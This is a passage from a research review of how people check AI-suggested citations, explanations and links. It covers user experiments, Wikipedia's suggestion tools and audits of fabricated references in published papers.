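An earlier experiment with an older model found a similar pattern. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia with the aim of fooling readers. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help, and the explanations came from GPT-3.5, which was right about 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants were right:

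| What people saw | AI's explanation right | AI's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

(People in the first, second and last rows never saw this explanation. For them, the columns show whether GPT-3.5's explanation of the same claim was right.)

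Across all claims, people were about equally accurate whether they were shown passages (73%) or explanations (74%). They were much faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help.

An explanation can include claims that are not in its source. When Si and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to support the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time for wins, it repeated the ranking and credited it to Wikipedia. Torre actually ranked fifth, and an exact quotation from the page could not have contained the error. Many participants told the researchers that explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages.

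Adding the passages to the explanation did not help significantly. People who saw the explanation and the passages together took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but they still judged only 43% of claims correctly when the explanation was wrong. With 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, a designer cannot assume that showing the source beside a confident explanation will cancel the explanation's influence.

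A newer experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its level of certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. Two documents were one click away on the same screen. Some participants also saw reasons for the verdict, some saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and some saw neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

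People used a wrong verdict 36% of the time when shown no explanation, 39% when shown reasons for the verdict and 32% when shown reasons for the uncertainty, but the differences were not significant. Participants also read far more than the chatbot users described earlier. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened a document. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people opened a linked source for only about a quarter of the answers that had links.

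Several features of the experiment may have kept the explanations from misleading people. The documents were on the same screen, and the explanations referred to specific parts of them, so a mismatch was easy to find. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports on the same experiment, notes that participants often used the documents to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any.

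The result doesn't contradict the one from CSIRO, because Warren and colleagues showed everyone a verdict. They tested whether adding an explanation to a verdict does harm, not whether people would do better with no verdict. Participants who saw an explanation were less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without one), perhaps because the explanation seemed to be enough. That did no measurable harm here, but it could if the documents were longer or the explanations less faithful to them.

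The researchers hid where the documents came from, and many participants complained that they couldn't fully trust evidence without knowing its source. Some looked for clues in the formatting or took statistics as a sign of quality. A citation tool that shows a passage should therefore also show who published it. Otherwise, reviewers may judge its reliability by whether it contains numbers.

### Quotations without a verdict

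The most detailed test of what to show reviewers used sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check each sentence in steps. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence for and against them, picked out exact quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured the AI's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed. Across 1,918 sentences, the AI's verdict matched that of specially trained human fact-checkers 87.7% of the time.

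The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right about only 60% of these. Online raters judged them with no help or with one of nine kinds of help, which ranged from search results alone to everything the AI had produced. One kind set two opposing arguments side by side. About 72 people took part for each kind.

Only search results with selected quotations raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. (The researchers also give the starting figure as 67.3%, which fits their detailed results better.) In the easier cases, where the AI's hidden verdict was right, quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% with no help to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with quotations and 61.5% with no help, a difference small enough to be chance.

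Raters who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict together were correct 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, but the effect of a verdict alone fell just short of statistical significance. This suggests that a tool that labels a source "supported, 95% confident" may mislead reviewers more than one that gives only the label.

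Showing raters opposing arguments prevented over-reliance but had no other benefit. Their accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any condition, though not significantly below that of raters with no help. The text was about twice as long as in the next longest version, so raters may have ignored it. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, arguments for and against also made people less likely to rely on the AI when it was wrong, but lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points when it was right. A model can usually generate arguments for either side, and the reader then has to work out which is sound.

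In the Gemini experiment, raters took longer with every kind of help, including quotations, than without it, probably because they had more to read. Irons and colleagues found that people were quicker with passages, but the comparison was with a whole article. A bonus for accurate work, worth as much as the hourly wage, did not reduce over-reliance, although rewards had made people use explanations more in the maze experiments described earlier.

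The raters' task also differed from citation review. They judged whether a sentence was true and could search the web themselves, whereas a citation reviewer judges whether a particular source supports the sentence.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

The 280 sentences came from routing by confidence, a way of dividing work between the AI and people. The AI judges every case, and its verdict stands if its confidence is above a threshold. People judge the rest. In the Gemini experiment, several raters judged each low-confidence sentence, and the majority decided.

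On its own, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 112 of those errors were among the 280 doubtful sentences, and about 124 were among the other 1,638. The majority verdict of raters who were shown quotations was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which left about 43 errors there. This reduced the total number of errors to about 167, for an accuracy of 91.3%.

People had to judge only 15% of the sentences, and those contained nearly half of the AI's errors, whereas a random sample of the same size would have contained about 15%. For a Wikipedia tool with few volunteers and thousands of suggestions, that is a large advantage over the random spot checks discussed earlier. But the AI had made about three quarters of the remaining errors confidently, so no person would see them.

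Quotations may have contributed less to the 91.3% accuracy than it first appears. Routing reached 89.3% with unaided raters, who worked in the first round of the study. The raters who saw quotations came later, and many had taken part in earlier rounds, so some of the two-point gain could come from practice. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to make accuracy look slightly higher than it would be on new sentences.

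A third round showed the effect of practice. Raters with no help now judged 74.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. With routing, accuracy across all the sentences was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with everything.

The AI was still right about only 60% of the doubtful sentences, so a rater who was right about 74% had little to gain from seeing its verdict and could easily do worse by leaning towards it. An experienced Wikipedia editor may be in the same position with a low-confidence suggestion, while a newcomer might benefit from the quotations. A designer who tests a display on beginners may therefore choose the wrong one for regular users.

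### Confidence on other kinds of task

Routing works only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong and people can do better in those cases. Neither condition held reliably in a wider test reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The test used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including expert science questions, questions about long stories, facts to find on the web, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered them.

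On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of people 49.9%. The best form of routing reached 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also of little use in identifying those questions. On the deception transcripts, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

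Checking citations may be closer to the Gemini task than to most of these, because the reviewer can look at the source. But the test shows that a confidence score useful on one kind of material can be worthless on another. Before using such a score to decide which citations people see, an organisation would also have to check a sample of the citations with high confidence scores.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, for questions on which its confidence was lowest. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. About two thirds of the benefit came from questions on which the AI's main answer was right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. When the main answer was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not significant. In those cases, people still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

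Participants tended to settle on the first answer and discount the other, even when the other was correct. A reviewer choosing from a ranked list of sources might do the same, so the order of the list could matter. The result is evidence against showing AI answers with explanations, but because the researchers did not test passages alone, it is not evidence that passages would have worked better.

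The suggested answers sometimes helped people with long texts. A participant who had missed a detail in a story could go back and look for it once the AI had proposed an answer. Reviewers could likewise use an explanation as a guide to where to look in the source, provided they then read that part.

### What a passage can leave out

The main objection to evidence passages is that they can be selective. If the AI chooses them, it can quote a sentence that supports the claim and leave out the next one, which limits or contradicts the claim. This risk was already noted for GopherCite's quotations.

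One claim used by Warren and colleagues was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from a meme that had cut a quotation short. According to the full quotation, a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A tool that showed only the part about badly placed windmills would quote the source accurately but still mislead the reviewer.

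Irons and colleagues compared simple answers with complex ones, which provides some evidence on missing text. For simple answers, such as the location of a study, accuracy was similar whatever people saw. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

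People shown passages accepted fewer of the complex answers than people shown the whole article. The researchers suggest that when three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm an answer, people preferred to reject it. If so, missing text mostly leads reviewers to reject good suggestions. This fits the results for SIDE, where crowd workers who saw one passage found no evidence in some sources that fully supported the claim. It also fits an earlier experiment by Butcher and colleagues, which Irons and colleagues mention, in which people extracted information faster from retrieved passages but missed more of it.

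The CSIRO experiment didn't test the danger the objection describes, which is a quotation taken out of context. Its wrong answers were invented, so nothing in the articles supported them, and people were right to reject an answer because the passages didn't confirm it. When a passage seems to confirm a claim and the limitation is on the next page, the same habit of relying on the passage leads people to accept the claim. The catch rate of about 81% for passages therefore can't be applied to such quotations, and the true rate for those could be far lower.

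The ten passages that Si and colleagues used contained all the evidence needed to judge 81.5% of the claims. People were less accurate on the rest, in some cases by a wide margin. Replacing the passages with explanations would not have solved this, because GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same passages. It judged 80.4% of the claims correctly when the evidence was complete and 67.6% when it wasn't. A model that reads the whole source could detect a limitation that the passages omit, but only if instructed to look for one.

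The good results for quotations in the Gemini experiment also depended on how the AI searched. The researchers had trained it to look for evidence both for and against each claim, so the quotations could undermine the AI's own verdict. Reviewers might not do as well with quotations from SIDE, which searches only for support.

A tool can reduce the risk by opening the whole source at the quoted passage, with the surrounding paragraphs visible. The experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that many people will read a document when it is that easy to reach, although the researchers warn that evidence taken out of context may be harder to spot in longer or more complex documents. How much to show could also depend on the claim. A paragraph is probably enough to confirm where a study took place, but checking a claim about what it found may require knowing who took part and how the researchers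 measured the result, which are often in different sections. The tool can show the whole of a source as short as the 1980 opioid letter, which has five sentences.

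## Records from Wikipedia's tools and programmes

Newcomers to Wikipedia have been accepting and rejecting machine suggestions since 2021, and the organisations that run these tools publish some of the results. These records are more realistic than the experiments because they come from people editing live articles. But hardly anyone planted errors or established which suggestions were right. The records mostly show how often people accept a suggestion and how often another editor later undoes the edit, which doesn't tell us how often reviewers catch wrong suggestions.

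### Approving links between articles

In "Add a link", a model suggests linking a word or phrase in a Wikipedia article to another Wikipedia article, and a newcomer accepts, rejects or skips each suggestion. Newcomers don't have to judge whether a source supports a claim, as they would with citations, but this is the closest large deployment of the approval step that a citation tool would use.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, launched its link-suggestion tool on four Wikipedias in May 2021 and had extended it to nearly all the others, but not the English or German ones, by the end of 2023. According to *Add a link*, the Foundation's running account of the project, the designers started with links partly because a wrong link does less damage to an article than a wrong reference or image. They expected about 75% of the suggestions to be right, and could have raised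 that figure only by offering fewer links.

Between May 27 and June 14, 2021, 160 people responded to 3,073 suggested links. They accepted 67.1%, rejected 23.4% and skipped the rest. The designers expected a quarter of the suggestions to be wrong, which would be about 770. People accepted about 2,060 and rejected or skipped about 1,010, so they could have accepted all of the wrong links or none of them.

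People who joined Wikipedia after the launch accepted more of the links than people with older accounts (72.4% against 65.1%) and rejected fewer (15.2% against 26.5%). If a quarter of the links the newer group saw were wrong, they rejected at most 61% of the wrong ones, though they may have skipped some of the rest.

In early 2022, the most common reason newcomers gave for rejecting a suggested link was that almost everyone knows what the thing is (53%). About a quarter of rejections were for links to the wrong article, which is the fault most like an unsupported citation.

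### Accepting everything

The tool warns newcomers that "Suggested links are machine-generated, and can be incorrect." The designers had planned to write "AI" instead of "machine", but the Foundation's specialists thought this would give people a false sense of how intelligent the algorithm was.

Before the launch, the team decided that a rejection rate above 30% would prompt a review of the algorithm. It set no minimum rejection rate, but later checked whether people were accepting everything. Of the 160 people, 41 had accepted every link they were shown. Among the 25 who had used the tool at least five times, only one had done so. The Wikimedia Foundation concluded that people who keep using the tool start to reject or skip links as needed.

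That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if nobody learned anything. People accepted 74% of the suggestions they didn't skip, and a typical edit involved two or three links. Someone accepting links at random at that rate would accept every link in five such edits only 1% to 5% of the time, a range that includes one person in 25 (4%).

The team considered stronger safeguards for a later tool that suggests images. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Add an image* lists a daily limit on edits and extra instructions for people who decide too quickly or accept too many suggestions. After early tests of the link tool, the designers also discussed a practice article with known right and wrong answers, which would have worked much like planted errors. The Foundation did build a setting that lets each Wikipedia limit the use of "Add a link", but it is off by default and is mainly meant to keep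 patrollers, the volunteers who check recent edits, from having to review too many minor changes.

### Newcomers and suggested images

"Add an image" proposes a picture for an article that has none. In several tests, its algorithm was right 65% to 80% of the time. During two weeks in late 2021, newcomers on phones accepted 41.7% of 127 suggestions, rejected 29.9% and skipped 28.3%. Other editors reverted 18.8% of the resulting edits within 48 hours, compared with 1.9% of edits made with "Add a link" on phones in the same period.

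The high revert rate is weak evidence that newcomers accepted poor matches, because there were only 69 image edits and choosing the picture was only part of the task. Newcomers also had to write a caption, and the team noticed that many left the guided steps at that point and saved their edits from the ordinary editor. The revert rate would include any suitable pictures that patrollers removed because of bad captions.

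A small test in April 2023 used a planted error. Six people, most of whom had never edited Wikipedia, each saw one good and one bad image for a section of an article. Five rejected the bad image, but only two accepted the good one. They were more inclined to reject a good image than to accept a bad one, though six people are far too few for a reliable rate.

### Why a surviving edit may still be wrong

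With no check of whether the links and images are right, the Foundation relies on reverts as its main measure of quality. The figures for individual edits vary widely:

| Edits | Period | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Links, accounts created after the launch | May–June 2021 | 9.7% of 290 |
| Links, older accounts | May–June 2021 | 5.1% of 958 |
| Links, on phones | Nov–Dec 2021 | 1.9% of 209 |
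| Images, on phones | Nov–Dec 2021 | 18.8% of 69 |
| Images for whole articles | August 2023 | 4.3% of 2,414 |
| Images for sections | August 2023 | About 9% of 688 |

In the first weeks, editors reverted 34.9% of the edits that new accounts made when the site only pointed them to an article that needed links. A revert rate of 9.7% is much better, but it does not show that 90% of the edits were right, because patrollers can miss errors. If newcomers had accepted links without looking at them, about a quarter of the accepted links would have been wrong, and patrollers could still have reverted only a tenth of the edits.

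The Wikimedia Foundation's *2021 Add a Link Experiment Analysis* (2021) gives three reasons why edits with wrong links may not be reverted. One edit often adds several links, and a patroller may leave it alone if most of them are improvements. A patroller may also remove only the bad links by hand, which the analysis does not count as a revert. On Wikipedias with a great many of these edits, some patrollers have found the edits usually acceptable and so check them less closely. The last reason resembles the complacency found in research on automation, in which a good record leads people to stop checking, which makes the record look even better.

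The Foundation also counts only reverts within 48 hours, so it misses errors that people notice later. Reverts can also overstate the number of errors, because editors undo accurate edits that they think add nothing.

The controlled experiment in that analysis covered 130,179 new accounts on ten Wikipedias between May and October 2021. The Foundation randomly gave 40% of them "Add a link", 40% the older unaided task and 20% neither. Newcomers with "Add a link" were more likely to make a first article edit that survived (24.2%, compared with 20.7% of those with neither task). Their revert rate was 23.8%, compared with 26.7%. This rate covers all the article edits they made in their first two weeks, including those unrelated to suggested links, so it is weak evidence about the links themselves.

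Later analyses had similar aims. One from March 2024, summarised in a Wikimedia Foundation newsletter, found that "Add an image" made newcomers on phones 17.0% more likely to make a first article edit. On English Wikipedia, where a fifth of newcomers had "Add a link" before September 2025, the Foundation planned to test the tool's effect on surviving first edits, retention and reverts. Every newcomer there got the tool on September 3, 2025, and the Foundation's *Product Analytics* compared the month before with the month after. The share of registered newer editors' edits that survived 48 hours rose from 82.9% to 83.7%. This is a small change across all their edits, and something else may have caused it, since there was no control group.

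Some experienced editors on Spanish Wikipedia proposed switching off the image tool because it made work for patrollers, and an administrator asked how many of the edits lasted. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Provide data on eswiki "Add an image" structured tasks* reports that between September 2024 and March 2025, editors reverted 4.43% of 722 edits made with the tool, compared with 27.03% of all article edits by newer editors. The tool's edits were evidently far from the worst that patrollers saw, but the revert rate doesn't measure the time a patroller may spend deciding to keep a mediocre picture.

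### The feedback gap

"Add a link" stops suggesting a link once a newcomer declines it, but it doesn't take later reverts into account. If a newcomer accepts a wrong link and an experienced editor removes it, the system still counts the acceptance as a success. It can then suggest the same link to another newcomer, as the Wikimedia Foundation's *When a Link Suggestion is reverted* explains.

An editor on English Wikipedia had to remove the same wrong link from the article on Cecil Duncan three times. The link led to the Eastern Canada Amateur Hockey Association, which existed from 1906 to 1909, but the article referred to a similarly named association from the 1940s. A newcomer would have to notice the dates to catch the mistake.

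This design does the most harm when errors are hard to spot. Suppose each newcomer has a 70% chance of declining a particular wrong link, and an experienced editor removes it whenever it gets through. The link will enter the article an average of 0.4 times before somebody declines it. If the chance is only 30%, about the rate at which the workers checking emissions figures caught broken rules, the link will enter an average of 2.3 times. One mistaken rejection is also enough to remove a good link.

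The Foundation is considering whether to stop suggesting any link that an editor has reverted, and whether to also use reverted links as negative examples when training the model. Neither remedy was in place by August 2026, when the task was still open and the solution still "TBD". A citation tool built the same way would keep offering an unsupported source to new reviewers after an expert had removed it. The remedies would help only with errors that somebody notices, and patrollers miss some errors and leave others in place.

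### Showing people the reasons for rejecting

In September 2020, before the launch, the designers watched recordings of ten people trying the link tool, five on each of two versions. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Structured tasks* reports that seeing the list of reasons for rejecting a link "seemed to help users think more critically about their decisions". The designers recommended making the list easier to reach.

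This is an impression from ten recordings. Nobody compared people who saw the list with people who didn't, or counted right and wrong decisions. The impression does fit the experiment in which students who had to write reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions. A ready-made list takes less work than writing reasons, and it alerts people to faults they might not have thought of. For citations, it might include "the source is about a different group of people", which a reviewer of the 1980 opioid letter needed to consider.

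The recordings also showed that, without such prompts, many people dismissed the instructions unread, even though they knew they were in a test. They judged links mostly from the small card, comparing the linked words with the proposed article's title and short description. As they went on, they paid less attention to the article they were editing, both in a version that showed the whole article and in one that showed only the relevant paragraph.

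### Tools that check existing citations

Wikipedia also has tools that check sources somebody has already cited. One is AI Source Verification, a script that a volunteer editor, Alaexis, wrote for other editors to add to their accounts. It takes the text between a citation and the previous one, downloads the cited source, and asks a language model whether the source supports the text. The editor sees the model's verdict and decides what to do.

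Alaexis tested several models and posted the results in the public discussion under the Wikimedia Foundation's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*. Claude did best, with a "specificity" of about 70% and less than 15% "false positives". These figures contradict each other under the usual definitions, since a specificity of 70% means a false positive rate of 30%. Alaexis probably meant that Claude flagged about 70% of the unsupported citations and wrongly flagged fewer than 15% of the supported ones. If so, in an article where 10 of 100 citations are unsupported, the script would flag 7 of them and up to 13 or 14 supported ones. An editor who removed every flagged source could therefore remove more good citations than bad ones.

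Some false flags may come from how the script prepares the text. In early 2026 it cut each source to 12,000 characters, so it could miss evidence late in a long report. It also couldn't handle a sentence that needs several sources, each for a different part.

A researcher at the Foundation has built a similar prototype. To test it, he collected 300 edits from December 2025 in which people had added a reference to English Wikipedia, and began checking the sources himself. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* gives his rough results for the first 51 citations, all by people with fewer than ten edits:

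| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Source supports the full claim | About 30% |
| Source supports part of it | About 25% |
| Source does not support it | About 25% |
| Source not in English | About 10% |
| Paywall, broken link or similar | About 10% |

Partial support was common because the statements were complicated, with an average of 4.5 separate claims each. The researcher counted four in a sentence stating that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. In most cases of partial support, he thought the whole statement was probably true, but the cited source didn't establish all of it.

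These figures provide a baseline for judging AI suggestions. Newcomers' own citations failed about as often as a fairly poor AI search tool's would, if the earlier guess of 10% to 30% for such a tool is right. But the sample is small, and some of the newcomers may have used a chatbot. Alaexis found a much lower failure rate in another set of Wikipedia citations, and the researcher agreed that this was probably closer to the rate for Wikipedia as a whole.

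The small model first used in the prototype did not seem effective. A larger open model, gpt-oss-20B, agreed fairly well with the researcher on 37 claims, but he did not calculate an accuracy rate. The larger model tended to be too strict, and in two cases it rejected a source partly over a minor detail, such as whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American.

The greater limitation is access to sources, which left the prototype unable to assess almost half of the new citations. Some had no web address, about a quarter of websites blocked the download, and others returned only an abstract or a paywall notice. In December 2025, people added citations in 78,460 edits through English Wikipedia's visual editor alone, so even a tool that covered half of these edits would have about one to check every minute. The Foundation had not decided whether to show the results to newcomers as they edit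 or to patrollers afterwards.

Neither tool has produced data on how often people follow a wrong verdict. Alaexis's script had 14 active users in early 2026. It records the model's verdicts but not the editors' verdicts, because editors have usually left the page by the time they have investigated a flagged citation. Alaexis suggested checking whether the editor then changes the citation. That would miss editors who read the source, found the model was wrong and rightly left the citation unchanged.

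### Asking for a source without suggesting one

Reference Check prompts newer editors to add a reference when they try to publish an edit that adds more than 50 characters without one. The editor can add a source or decline and give a reason. Unlike the tools above, it proposes nothing and gives no verdict, so editors have no suggestion to over-rely on, but they have to do the whole search themselves.

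Neisler (2024), in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, reports a trial on 11 Wikipedias from February to April 2024 of Reference Check, which asks editors for sources. Among edits adding new text, 19% in the control group included a reference and survived 48 hours, compared with 42.4% in the group with Reference Check. The share that included a reference but was reverted within 48 hours was also higher with Reference Check, at 6.2% compared with 2%. Editors therefore reverted 9.5% of the edits with references in the control group and 12.8% in the Reference Check group. The additional edits with references seem to have been somewhat worse than those people would have made anyway.

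The overall revert rate still fell, from 25.6% to 23.4% of the edits that qualified for the prompt. But some people gave up when they saw the prompt. Completed edits fell by 10% overall and by 24% on phones, so the revert rate may have fallen partly because people abandoned weaker edits.

A second trial, on English Wikipedia in November and December 2025, had similar results. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* reports that 56.3% of edits that added new text had a surviving reference without Reference Check, compared with 68.3% with it. On phones, the share more than doubled, from 22.0% to 47.8%. Among edits that qualified for the prompt, the revert rate fell from 24.5% to 22.1% on computers and from 43.6% to 33.3% on phones, although the drops could be due to chance under the most cautious analysis.

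Neither trial checked whether the sources supported the text. In the second, editors were also much less likely to revert an edit if it had a new reference. Edits with references may be better, but patrollers may also take a reference as a sign of quality without opening it. The people who trusted chatbot answers more when the answers had citations apparently did the same. If so, an unsupported citation would make a wrong statement more likely to stay in the article.

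### Wiki Education's review of student articles

The clearest evidence that bad citations can survive on Wikipedia comes from Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains university students and others to write articles. It brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. In 2025 it used Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, to check the 3,078 new articles written in its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before the release of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

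Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the flagged articles had invented references, fewer than its staff had expected. More than two thirds failed verification because their sources, though mostly real and relevant, did not support the cited claims. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. The articles were written with older chatbots, but the pattern matches the tests of models with web search.

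The two-thirds figure is a share of the articles that Pangram flagged, not of citations. Wiki Education did not report the same check on a sample of the other 2,900 articles, so the review can't show how much worse the AI-written ones were. The students also had no accept button. A student who pasted in a chatbot's text approved its claims and citations together, and nobody recorded whether any students opened the sources.

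Most of the edits that staff eventually reverted had looked acceptable until somebody read the sources, so a patroller with only a minute to check them would have had little reason to revert them. Even after the problems were discovered, other Wikipedia editors removed the deletion notices that staff had placed on several of the articles. A tool that counted surviving edits as successes would have learned to produce more edits like these.

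Wiki Education changed its programme in the second half of 2025. A new training module tells participants never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia. Pangram now checks their edits almost immediately. If it flags something, participants get an automatic email and staff remove the flagged text from live articles. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the participant must then go through the text claim by claim and quote the source paragraph that each claim summarises before the text is allowed back. None of the experiments on effort tested putting this work on the person who wants to keep the citation. Neither of Wiki Education's accounts gives the share of removed text that came back.

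Since these changes, the share of student work that Pangram flags has fallen to just above 10%. Wiki Education credits its training and alerts, which is plausible, but it had no control group. Students may also have switched to tools that make AI text harder to detect, and Wiki Education acknowledges that it cannot measure how much Pangram misses. The fall therefore isn't direct evidence that citations have improved. Two newer exercises address citations more directly. In one, students try to verify text that Pangram flagged in an earlier participant's work against its source. In the other, they check whether a fellow student's sources support the claims.

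Wiki Education still recommends AI for finding sources. In an anonymous survey of seven classes in autumn 2025, 87% of 102 responses described AI as helpful for the task at hand, and students praised it for finding reliable sources, among other uses. Some said they hadn't used everything it offered because parts were irrelevant, but nobody checked the sources they kept.

### Missing figures for reference-finding tools

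No maker of a product that finds references for a writer's claims appears to have published both how often people accept its suggestions and how many of the accepted ones are wrong. For "Add a link", which suggests links rather than references, there are figures on how often people accept suggestions, but only reverts as a stand-in for how many accepted links are wrong. For the source-checking tools, there is some data on the model's errors but none on users' decisions.

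A company or volunteer group could fill this gap without an experiment. It would need to record every suggestion and decision, then have someone read a random sample of accepted and rejected sources without knowing which were which. The Foundation's researcher has already done the reading part for 51 citations. If readers found 10 unsupported citations among 100 accepted ones, the residual error would be about 10%, plausibly between roughly 6% and 17%. The rejected sample would show how many good sources reviewers had rejected, and the two samples together would give the catch rate.

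## Audits of published references and surveys of authors and peer reviewers

Anyone can check a published reference list. In 2026, research teams released three large audits that searched mainly for fabricated references, the errors that software finds most easily.

### An estimate from missing titles

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers were preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, posted online before or without peer review. The rest were a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research.

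Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then set aside entries that weren't academic works and helped repair titles that the software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% without a match. The researchers looked these up in Google Scholar and counted those they still couldn't find as unmatched.

An unmatched title may be invented, but the author may also have mistyped it, or the databases may lack the work. Zhao and colleagues did not try to classify each case. The share of unmatched titles had been stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as the ordinary rate of error and anything above it as fabrication. For example, if 1.0% of titles had no match before chatbots and 1.3% had none afterwards, the estimated fabrication rate would be 0.3%, but this method would not identify which references were fabricated.

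By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. For all of 2025, the researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated references in these four collections, assuming the trend up to August continued.

Anything else that made titles harder to find after 2022 would inflate this estimate. But the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing, which suggests that AI caused much of it. The method can also undercount, because it accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it. A fabricated reference that had spread from paper to paper would therefore be counted as real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. A reviewer who searches for such a title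 may find an entry and conclude that the work exists.

Fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. The share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 1.4 percentage points in PubMed Central and by 7.4 points on SSRN. The share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.02 points in PubMed Central and 2.0 points on SSRN. This makes spot checks weak, because if one reference in a list of 50 is invented, a peer reviewer who looks up five has a one in ten chance of finding it.

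Rates were highest in computer science and the social sciences, and in papers by small teams. Affected papers also tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than those on comparable papers, and in PubMed Central 27% fewer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature less well find it harder to spot a paper that doesn't exist.

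Moderators and journals stopped few of the fabricated references. arXiv's moderators decide whether a manuscript is fit to post and don't systematically check its references. Zhao and colleagues estimate, from 30,981 manuscripts the moderators rejected, that 78.8% of fabricated references got through moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Journals removed about 15%, whereas the workers who compared emissions figures with a table caught roughly two thirds of the planted errors. Those workers had the evidence in front of them and their only task was to find errors, while peer reviewers mostly have other things to judge.

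### Why the *Lancet* audit found far fewer

A letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026 reported a similar rise but many fewer cases. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University started the audit described in the letter after finding one fabricated reference, according to the news site ThePrint. HealthDay (2026) reports that the team examined about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central published between January 2023 and February 18, 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

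Some of those references were in the same paper, so the share of papers affected is lower. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts that share at 1 paper in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their rates of fabricated references differ by a factor of about twenty. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references there were fabricated in August 2025, or about 1 in 370. The *Lancet* letter's figure for the last quarter of 2025 was 51.3 per 10,000 papers, or about 1 in 7,700 references, given an average of 39 checked references per paper.

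Most of the gap probably arises because Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed number, which left out 23% of the total. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so the excluded references probably contained most of the fabrications. The two audits would agree if about 1.1% of the excluded references were fabricated, which is plausible but untested.

The *Lancet* team also used a stricter standard. They labelled individual references, used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as a shortened title, and called a reference fabricated only if they couldn't find it in any of their databases. According to *Practical Neurology*, they estimated how many of their flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they had missed. Their count is therefore better read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer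 to the true total, but it depends on the assumption that only AI changed the unmatched rate.

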